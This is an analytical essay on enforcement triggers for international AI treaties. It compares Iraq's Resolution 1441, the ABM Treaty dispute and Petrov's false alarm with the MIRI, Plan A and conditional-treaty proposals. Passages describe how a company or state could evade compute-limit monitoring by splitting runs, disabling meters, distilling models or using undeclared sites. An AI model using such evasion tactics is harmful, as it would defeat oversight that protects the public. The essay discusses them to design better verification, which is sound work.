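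They meant different things. Mexico's ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, meant that nobody could use force without the Council's explicit agreement. Negroponte meant that the Council would discuss any further breach. He added that if the Council then failed to act, the resolution did not stop any state from enforcing earlier UN resolutions. Members also disagreed about who could report a breach. According to the United Nations, Negroponte said any UN member could, while China and Russia wanted reports to come only from the inspectors.

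Four days after the vote, Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, that the Council was basically telling Iraq to "comply or else". Goldsmith replied that "the question was who was to decide the 'or else'". The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation, recorded the exchange in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, published in 2016. The inquiry found that the drafters had deliberately left the question open because the members needed ambiguity to reach consensus.

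The United States and Britain argued that a serious enough breach would end the ceasefire and revive the authority to use force from 1990. Their case depended on whether the Council had to decide that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity. In confidential advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003, the Attorney-General (2003) set out both readings:

| Wording of Resolution 1441 | Argument that states could act without a new decision | Argument that the Council had to decide |
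|---|---|---|
| Failure to comply "shall constitute a further material breach" (paragraph 4) | The Council had made the finding in advance | The same paragraph sends each failure to the Council "for assessment" |
| The Council will meet "to consider the situation" (paragraph 12) | "Consider" does not mean "decide", and French and Russian proposals to require a decision had failed | If the meeting could not affect the outcome, it would be a formality |
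| The meeting's aim is "to secure international peace and security" (paragraph 12) | The Council may take further measures but need not | This is the language of the Council's own power to decide on force |

The United States held that a breach was a matter of objective fact, which each state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other state that agreed, and Britain had always held that only the Council could assess a breach. American officials were sure that France had knowingly accepted a discussion without a decision. But Goldsmith had little evidence of this beyond a couple of telegrams, and the private talks had left no agreed records. He concluded that there was a "reasonable case" for going to war without another resolution, but that a court might well disagree.

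Six days later, Goldsmith decided that the case for war was the "better view". That view still required strong evidence that Iraq had failed to comply, so his office asked Blair to confirm that he judged this to be so. Blair's office replied the next day that it was his "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry could not tell what specific grounds Blair had relied on. The letters did not mention the inspectors' views, which Goldsmith had said would be highly significant. *Letter dated 5 March 2003* (de Villepin, Ivanov and Fischer, 2003) had described the inspections as producing encouraging results.

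On 17 March Goldsmith (2003) told Parliament that it was "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply, and that the authority to use force had therefore revived. The invasion began three days later, and the United States justified it to the Council on the same ground in its *Letter dated 20 March 2003* (US Mission to the United Nations, 2003). Investigators later found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

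Resolution 1441 set out a trigger and gave it a legal label, but did not clearly specify who should decide whether the trigger had been met. The governments that wanted to act therefore decided for themselves, relying on a text that others had accepted because they thought it ruled out such unilateral decisions. No court ruled on which reading was right, and the Iraq Inquiry expressed no view on whether the war was legal. An AI treaty could create the same problem if it released each party from its limits after a "serious" breach by the other without specifying who decides whether a breach is serious.

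### The missile treaty and "other physical principles"

Precise technical language can also fail if the technology changes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. According to NTI's summary, Article V banned developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II described a defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

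The ABM Treaty's negotiators knew that lasers, for example, might one day be able to intercept missiles. They added Agreed Statement D, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, which covers systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created such a system, the parties would discuss specific limits on it, and neither could deploy it in the meantime.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development based on new physical concepts. Until then the administration had told Congress and US allies that the bans in Article V applied to weapons based on such concepts.

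Paul Nitze, a presidential adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the next day. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he judged the legal question ambiguous. Both governments agreed that to "create" a system could include developing and testing it, so Statement D might permit both. But the rest of the treaty suggested that any such permission covered only fixed, land-based systems. The negotiating record showed that in 1972 the Americans had wanted strict controls on future systems and the Soviets had resisted, so McFarlane was claiming a freedom that Soviet negotiators had defended and his own side had opposed.

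Nitze also saw how the new reading could backfire. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States considered a violation. The Soviets replied that the radar would track objects in space, which another agreed statement allowed. American officials had to answer that this statement made sense only as part of the whole treaty, and they could hardly insist on that while reading Statement D by itself for American lasers. Nitze added that the traditional reading already allowed the whole planned programme, which was to cost $26 billion over five years.

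The Soviet Union, many European allies and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of 1972, protested. Later that month, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice while maintaining that the broad one was fully justified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*.

The legal argument continued for years. A defence of the broad reading, also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), pointed out that Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's main articles already covered future systems. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, studied the secret negotiating record in 1987 and concluded that it supported the narrow reading. The State Department's legal adviser had found support for the broad reading in the same papers. According to a memorandum published by the US State Department,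 some officials suggested an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation".

The drafters of an AI treaty will face this problem sooner, because AI methods change faster than missile defences did. A treaty that limits "training" might not cover a model that keeps learning while people use it. If the parties have not agreed on a rule for new methods, each will be tempted to decide that the limit does not cover its own.

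### The false alarm of September 1983

Governments had years to argue about lasers, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to decide whether the United States had started a nuclear war. Although his case involved a warning system and no treaty, it isolates the step between receiving a signal and concluding what it means.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow when the computers reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, since Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Soviet satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

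Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. He doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. He kept a false finding from reaching his superiors at a time when they might have believed it. They would still have had to decide whether to launch, so it goes too far to say, as people sometimes do, that his decision alone prevented a war.

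A clause triggered by five reported launches would have taken effect regardless of Petrov's reasoning. He relied on knowledge of what an attack would look like, which nobody had programmed into the computers. Inspectors of a data centre might similarly know that a sudden rise in power use came from a cooling test, even though every meter showed a breach.

Human doubt is not a dependable safeguard, however. Petrov was an engineer, and he thought colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on as genuine. His freedom to judge the alarm false also meant he could have dismissed a real one.

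### Whether officials can explain anything away

Some critics think this problem defeats even a well-designed agreement. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* raises it against AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for a negotiated slowdown. Algorism, which promotes a code of conduct for people and AI systems, published the essay. According to a note at the end, the author drafted it with several AI systems. The essay praises the plan's monitoring but argues that every instrument still depends on a person's judgement. Someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the computing records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project.

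The essay's best evidence is the plan's own list of ways it could fail. In those scenarios, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies, officials approve weak safety arguments because they want to succeed, and a leader convinces himself that it is time to race ahead.

History supports this objection. The IAEA's governors avoided the word "non-compliance" when they disliked its consequences. Officials can also convince themselves on weak evidence that there has been a breach, as happened with Iraq. The essay does not discuss this danger.

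The usual reply is that incentives matter more than character. If a government knows it would lose more than it gained by cheating, its officials have no reason to excuse cheating. The essay accepts this argument for things inspectors can count, but not for ambiguous evidence. That distinction is sound, but drafters can decide how much of the evidence is ambiguous. For example, no British official could have explained away Japan's failure to accept the 14-inch gun limit by April 1937.

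Procedural rules can further limit the excuses available to officials. If both governments receive the same meter readings and have agreed on a formula, an official who rejects the result has to say which reading or which step is wrong. The treaty could require that explanation in writing within five days. Blair confirmed his view of Iraq's conduct in a single sentence. If he had been required to list the evidence, his staff would at least have had to compare it with the inspectors' reports.

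The essay's remedy is six commitments, including truthfulness and repairing harm, that officials would adopt before a crisis. Adopting them could do no harm, but an official who has explained away a warning usually believes his explanation, so a promise to be truthful would not stop him.

### Definitions, commissions and arbitrators

A technical annex lets the parties settle many questions before anyone knows whom the answers will hurt. For example, the ABM Treaty's agreed statements measured a radar's *potential* by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. The parties used three million as the dividing line, so they could classify a radar without determining its purpose. With a 100-square-metre antenna, a 40,000-watt radar would be above the line and a 20,000-watt radar would be below it.

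In 1987 Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had been the American delegation's lawyer in 1972, agreed that the laser dispute was really about what counted as a component. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a Soviet scientist suggesting that the two sides list the new technologies and set a threshold for each, as they had done for radars. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1987 that the treaty needed periodic updating.

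The parties eventually tried this for defences against shorter-range missiles. Under agreements signed in 1997, the treaty would not restrict interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, each country still had to judge its own compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The negotiations took about four years, and the agreements never entered into force.

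An AI annex could settle the two-stage run in one line by counting all the computation that went into a model, including any earlier model it started from. The company's total would then be 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the limit. But the company could instead train a new model from scratch on the old one's answers. Unless the annex covered this too, it would again be unclear whether the old model's computation counts.

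No list of methods will be complete, so the annex also needs a default for those it omits. If unlisted methods are unrestricted until the parties agree to restrict them, companies will look for them. If they count towards the limit until the parties agree otherwise, a government can slow its rival's harmless research by refusing to agree. Counting them by default is safer for the largest training runs, where a surprise would be most dangerous, and the treaty could exempt smaller runs.

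Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union took new questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. The officials could discuss ambiguous activities and propose changes, but neither side could outvote the other.

In the 1970s the commission worked fairly well. The United States complained in 1975 that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against long-range missiles, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the United States changed them. Privacy helped because a government could correct something without admitting a violation.

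The commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American satellites had found in 1983. In 1988 the United States was still trying to get the Soviets to dismantle it, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* shows. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. A commission that needs both sides' agreement can clear up misunderstandings but cannot overcome a refusal to agree. An AI treaty should use such a commission for ordinary questions and send a dispute elsewhere if the commission has not resolved it within, say, ten days.

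Arbitrators with a fixed deadline could take over at that point. Sports arbitrators at the Olympic Games normally decide urgent cases within 24 hours. In British construction disputes, an adjudicator usually has 28 days, and both sides must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator reaches a final one. The construction model suits an AI treaty well because a quick ruling doesn't have to be perfect if a later one can replace it.

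Such a panel has to exist before a dispute begins. Its members would need security clearances, access to technical staff and the same protection from blocked appointments as an inspectorate. The treaty should state what happens if the panel misses its deadline.

Great powers dislike outside judges. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice and rejected the 1986 judgment. Both governments might tolerate a panel that could answer only narrow questions, such as whether two stages of training count as one run under the annex. They would be much less likely to let it decide whether one of them had acted in bad faith.

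### Stopping first and arguing afterwards

Even a good panel needs time, and without an interim measure the accused government benefits from every day of delay. In the two-stage example, the company could finish its model while lawyers were still exchanging documents. Suppose instead that training stops for 14 days when the inspectors certify that the combined total has passed the limit. The company then has a reason to hand over its records quickly, because it loses time until the panel has what it needs. If the panel decides that there were two lawful runs, the company resumes training and finishes its second stage on day 49 instead of day 35.

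A cheap first step also makes agreement on the evidence less important. Suppose that ignoring a real breach would cost a government 100 units. A mistaken halt would cost it 1, and mistakenly abandoning the treaty would cost 60. If either step would fully prevent the harm from a real breach, acting is better than doing nothing when the chance of a breach is above

cost of a mistaken step / (cost of a mistaken step + 100).

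A halt is justified if the chance of a breach is above about 1 per cent, and leaving the treaty is justified if it is above 37.5 per cent. If one government puts the chance at 5 per cent and another at 30 per cent, they disagree badly about the evidence, but both should support a halt and stay in the treaty.

The accused government has more to lose from a halt. If it would lose 10 units from a mistaken halt, its threshold for halting is about 9 per cent, so it would refuse at 5 per cent. This is a reason to make the halt automatic, because a government might accept the rule in advance, when it does not know whether it will be accuser or accused, and still reject it in a crisis.

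In March 2003 the first step under discussion was an invasion, which nobody could undo. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council on 7 March that the remaining disarmament work would take months. The United States and Britain already had large forces waiting in the region, so further delay was expensive. Shultz's promise to keep to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was much easier to reverse. It preserved the American legal claim while postponing the tests that might have destroyed the treaty.

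A halt is never completely reversible, because the company cannot recover the lost days. Leaving 500,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost $336 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip. A compensation fund could cover that if the alarm proved false, but it could not restore a lead over a competitor. Rivals might also request halts just to cause delay, so the treaty could limit the number each party may request per year, much as New START limited inspections.

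The halt should end on the 14th day unless the panel extends it, because otherwise an unresolved question could become a permanent ban. The only exception should be for a company or government that has withheld records the panel asked for, since it could otherwise wait out the 14 days and restart without providing them.

None of this works at a secret site, because nobody can halt a training run if they do not know where it is. The complying government can still take a reversible first step of its own by preparing its data centres without starting to train.

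## What three AI treaty proposals would make automatic

Researchers have drafted agreements that would stop or slow the training of powerful AI models. A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, would ban large training runs from the start. One from the AI Futures Project would pause training and later resume it under joint supervision. A third, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, would stop a project only if auditors judged its risks unacceptable. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but they are detailed enough to show who would make each decision.

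### MIRI's limits on training

MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of its articles but changes who makes the decisions.

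Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval. These limits are very low. The company with 500,000 chips in the earlier examples would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 83 minutes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times that much compute to train.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so models trained within even this limit would quickly become more capable. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods as well as large runs.

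The head of the treaty's agency could also lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the earlier limits would return after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved the lower ones. Governments have usually resisted limits that tighten automatically. This clause avoids that problem because its only automatic step is the return to the earlier, looser limits.

The rules on chips are closer to a full automatic clause. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility. Each government must submit a register of these chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone can tell whether a register is late, but the draft sets no fixed penalty, so the council would have to choose one.

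MIRI's definitions settle some of the disputes described earlier. For example, inspectors count total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a company cannot halve its total by choosing a different number format. But the definition of a training run doesn't require a company to add together successive runs on the same model. An annex should close this gap, because a company could otherwise try to build a large model in 120 stages of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, none of which would need approval.

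### Two councils and two kinds of silence

In the website version, a company can start a training run it has reported if the agency has not replied within 30 days. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by saying that it needs more time, so the deadline protects the company only if the agency fails to respond at all. In the other version, the run cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, approve it in writing. Either can refuse, so each country could block the other's medium-sized training runs by not signing.

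The councils differ even more. The website version has a council of 15 states that decides most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are included but have no veto. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every new measure. Either can also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections.

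The two-member council is more realistic, since neither government seems likely to let 13 others outvote it on AI. But it lets either government block almost any action against itself. For example, the council has to approve challenge inspections, so the United States could veto one on American territory.

### Permission to attack

The website version allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. These can include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a party can act only after sanctions or similar measures have failed. It must have "credible evidence", use only necessary and proportionate means, and publish its reasons as soon as security permits.

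Each state decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, as the naval powers did under the escalator clause of 1936. If a state's action meets the treaty's conditions, the treaty automatically bars the other parties, including the one under attack, from retaliating. The council reviews the action only afterwards.

This promise would be hard to rely on. A government whose data centre has just exploded will probably deny that the evidence was credible, and so will not consider itself bound to hold back. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The Charter also prevails over other treaties. A state that never joined the AI treaty would not have promised anything.

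Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a party that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove all its large groups of chips from its territory or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to protective actions after it left. Finke's proposed agreement would let a party leave with four months' notice and keep its data centres. MIRI's terms would make withdrawal much less dangerous for the other parties, but they would also make a cautious government reluctant to join.

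Scher and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. One is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Another is that the plan leaves the world's AI chips in working order, so a country that openly broke the treaty could move quickly. They concede that dismantling the chip industry would give others much longer to react, because rebuilding it might take a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could keep using existing AI models.

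### AI 2040 and its pause

The AI Futures Project shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence but doubts that a complete halt would last. It thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race might then resume in worse conditions. Its alternative, Plan A, appeared in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

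Scher and colleagues agree that a short halt of perhaps five years might greatly reduce the danger. But they think it might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI reliably pursue the aims people give it. Governments could always end a long halt early. The disagreement is partly a matter of degree. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one of the people who wrote it said that a complete halt was a serious option and might even be better.

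Under Plan A, the United States and China declare their data centres and let each other monitor them. They then pause all new training but keep running finished models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to enforce the pause. The pause is the most automatic part of the plan because it applies to everyone at once and the devices do not depend on a minister's order.

After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms. The plan gives much less detail about how the two governments would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a method that would let models keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators think it is too dangerous. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a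 ban if the United States adopts it too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that this is ordinary power politics with better information. It argues that an international agreement should narrow what governments have to bargain over, and gives the WTO's dispute system as an example of a system designed to do that. A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thought that openness about research and a strong deterrent would together be a significant improvement, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case.

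That reply is reasonable if the alternative is no agreement. But the critic is right that governments would want to know the procedure before signing, because Plan A also makes each government's computers vulnerable to the others.

### A threat to the chips

Plan A's deterrent is called *mutually assured compute destruction*. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's rival could easily reach them. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its own chips to prevent their capture. The reverse happens in Mongolia. A country that breaks the agreement to get ahead therefore loses much of the computing power it needs to do so.

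Under Plan A, each government still has to decide that the deal has ended and order its forces to act. That leaves more choice than Schelling's army had after it burned a bridge so that it could not retreat. The critic contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government might also start destroying chips for some other reason. For example, China could gain from destroying both countries' AI chips if it came to depend on them less than the United States did.

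Forethought worries that the threat might not be credible. The United States would probably be ahead by the time the agreement collapsed, and it could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. China would then suffer large economic losses without catching up. Both governments would carry out the threat only if they were still convinced that a rapid race would be intolerably dangerous, and a new president in either country might not be.

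A rough calculation shows how much this conviction matters. Suppose the destruction would do a government 10 units of harm, an AI takeover would do it 100, and destroying the chips would remove the danger completely. The government should carry out the threat only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 10 per cent. A president who put the chance at 15 per cent would act, but a successor who put it at 5 per cent would not. A rival that noticed the change could cheat with little fear.

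The monitoring has also drawn criticism because it would let governments read most of what people and companies send to AI models. The forum critic points out that full protection against storing users' data would cover at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, while the limit for unprotected computing is a million times higher. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. Negotiators should probably accept a larger share, since a treaty that exposed everyone's private requests would give people a good reason to oppose it.

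### A pause that depends on a finding of risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other plans and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require less of governments at first. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models for governments, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

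The size of the training run would trigger the audits automatically, but the pause would require someone to decide how much risk is unacceptable. The institutes work for governments that may want different answers. China was not a member when nine governments and the European Commission launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. Even if it joined, an American institute and a Chinese one could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

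Scher and colleagues give the main argument against waiting for a finding of risk, though they were not writing about this treaty. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the finding might come after a company has trained a dangerous one. Governments would then have to control everyone who could run that model as well as anyone who might train another.

Supporters of a conditional treaty can reply that the proposal is meant to allow better tests as researchers develop them, and that such a treaty is easier to sign. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated gives up little unless the auditors find otherwise. But that government would have a strong reason to resist an unwelcome finding later, much as the IAEA's governors avoided the word "non-compliance".

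The drafters could make the pause automatic by reversing the default. Training would stop at the compute threshold and resume only when the auditors certified the risk was acceptable. A disagreement between two institutes would then keep the model paused. Governments that doubt the danger would be less willing to sign that version, since they would have to prove that their companies' models were safe.

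### Which steps are automatic

In the table, "automatic" means that the agreement's terms or a machine determine what happens at that step. "Body" means that an agency, council or network of institutes decides, and "states" means that governments decide.

| Clause | Trigger | Finding | Legal effect | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: chip register is late | Automatic | Automatic | Body | States |
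| MIRI: run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic | States | Automatic | States |
| MIRI: approved run shows worrying behaviour | Body | Body | Body | States |
| MIRI: protective action | States | States | Automatic | States |
| Plan A: first pause in training | Automatic | States | Automatic | Mostly automatic |
| Plan A: ban on a new research method | States | States | States | States |
| Plan A: destruction of chips | States | States | States | States |
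| Conditional treaty: audits | Automatic | Body | Automatic | States |
| Conditional treaty: pause | Body | Body | Body | States |

States carry out every clause except Plan A's first pause, which depends on devices that engineers would have to build and both governments would have to trust. The late register is the only breach for which nobody has to make a finding, and it is also the least serious. The duty to stop an illegal training run, the breach that MIRI worries about most, is automatic but depends on the host government finding the run.

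### An illegal run under the MIRI draft

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips in a declared data centre. At the speed in the earlier examples, they perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day. The agency has approved a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which should end on the 27th day. The company keeps going and passes 10²⁴ FLOP on the 29th, and inspectors notice two days later.

Under the website version, a party that "discovers" a run above the limit must report it to the agency and halt it. If the host government accepts the inspectors' figures and orders the company to stop on day 31, the run stops about 7 per cent above the limit. It can resume only if the agency approves, so delay now usefully hurts the company.

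But the host might say that the inspectors have miscounted and that it has discovered nothing. The agency has express power to pause a training run because of worrying capabilities or behaviour, but not because of its size. It can also require chips to be switched off if it can't be sure that nobody is using them for forbidden work. A lawyer could argue that this second power covers a run the inspectors can see, but the drafters should say so explicitly.

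A rival government could start the dispute procedure on day 32. The host would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, by day 37. After that, the council has no deadline. If the council took 30 days to find a violation and the company stopped that same day, the run would have reached about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the council took 454 days, as long as the IAEA's Board took to report Iran, the run could reach 17 times the limit.

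Scher and colleagues' version handles the first step better. A host must halt an illegal run that it discovers through its own checks "or otherwise", which seems to include being told by an inspector. But if the host is the United States or China and still refuses, it can veto the technical body's orders and block the council. The draft also allows chips that the council can switch off remotely, but only with the host's agreement. The rival would be left with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and sabotage, and could not rely on any modest treaty penalty.

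### The same run with a 14-day halt

The drafters could replace the host's discovery with a meter reading:

> If two independent meters at a declared site show that a training run has exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator shall stop the run within 24 hours. The operator may resume after 14 days unless a majority of the council votes to extend the halt.

| | MIRI text, host cooperates | MIRI text, host disputes the count | Rewritten clause |
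|---|---|---|---|
| Run passes the limit | Day 29 | Day 29 | Day 29 |
| Work stops | Day 31 | Day 67, if the council takes 30 days | Day 30 |
| Total computation by then | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Work can resume | When the agency approves | When the agency approves | Day 44, unless a majority extends the halt |

The rewrite's main benefit is a faster halt when the host disagrees. The host can still dispute the count, but the run stops in the meantime. This would help even if the council consisted of only the United States and China, because either country could block an extension of the halt but not its first 14 days.

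The rewritten clause is also better for an innocent company, because a halt caused by a mistake ends after two weeks even if nobody admits the mistake. At the price used earlier, leaving 1,000 chips idle for that long would cost only about $670,000. Under the MIRI text, the halt lasts until the agency approves the run, and the agency has no deadline.

Ending the halt after 14 days works much less well when the company has broken the limit. Suppose seven members of the 15-state council vote to extend the halt, three vote against and five abstain. The extension fails, and the company can resume its illegal run. Seven votes would not have been enough to find a violation under the MIRI text either, but a run the host had already halted would have stayed halted. A better clause would use the 14 days to check again by a different method. If inspectors confirmed the breach, the halt would continue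 until a majority voted to end it.

The clause also has a drafting problem. The meter measures a running total, so the reading will still be above 10²⁴ FLOP when the company resumes. Read literally, the clause would stop the run again at once, and the halt would never end. The treaty could instead require a new 14-day halt, without a council vote, after every further 10²³ FLOP. With 1,000 chips, the company would work for about three days between halts and would need about 169 days instead of 29 to double its total from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would still be breaking the treaty, but its rivals would have much more time to respond.

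The meters are the largest risk. Power sensors and network taps cannot yet reliably establish what chips have computed, so negotiators would have to start with a cruder measure, such as the number of chips assigned to the run and the hours they ran. A company could try to fool that count by splitting its work between several runs. A rival could also break into the meters and stop a lawful run. Requiring two independent meters to agree before an alarm makes this harder, but it also lets the company prevent an alarm by disabling either one. A missing reading should therefore bring an inspector to the site the same day.

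If the company ignores the meters, an official will still need authority under national law to order it to stop. Without that authority, the 14-day period in the clause's second sentence could start from a halt that never happened.

### What happens at an undeclared site

Neither version would stop the same 1,000 chips at a secret site, because the site would have no treaty meters and no inspectors to notice the total. A host government that had hidden the site would not report it.

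MIRI's low limits make hidden sites more important. At the speed used above, 10,000 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days but would need almost eight years to pass 10²⁷. A hundred chips would pass 10²⁴ in less than ten months. Scher and colleagues think investigators could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

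A single secret run just above the limit would probably not give a country a decisive advantage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them can be downloaded. The greater danger is a hidden team with a much better training method, which could build a far more capable model with the same amount of computation. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research, but a ban on research is even harder to verify than a limit on chips.

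If an intelligence agency or whistleblower identified a suspicious building, the website version would allow a challenge inspection. A majority of the council would have to approve it, and the host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but the company could still send its model elsewhere over the internet. The host must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another way to delay. The treaty could prevent that by requiring each government to approve a list of inspectors when it joins, so that it cannot object to them later.
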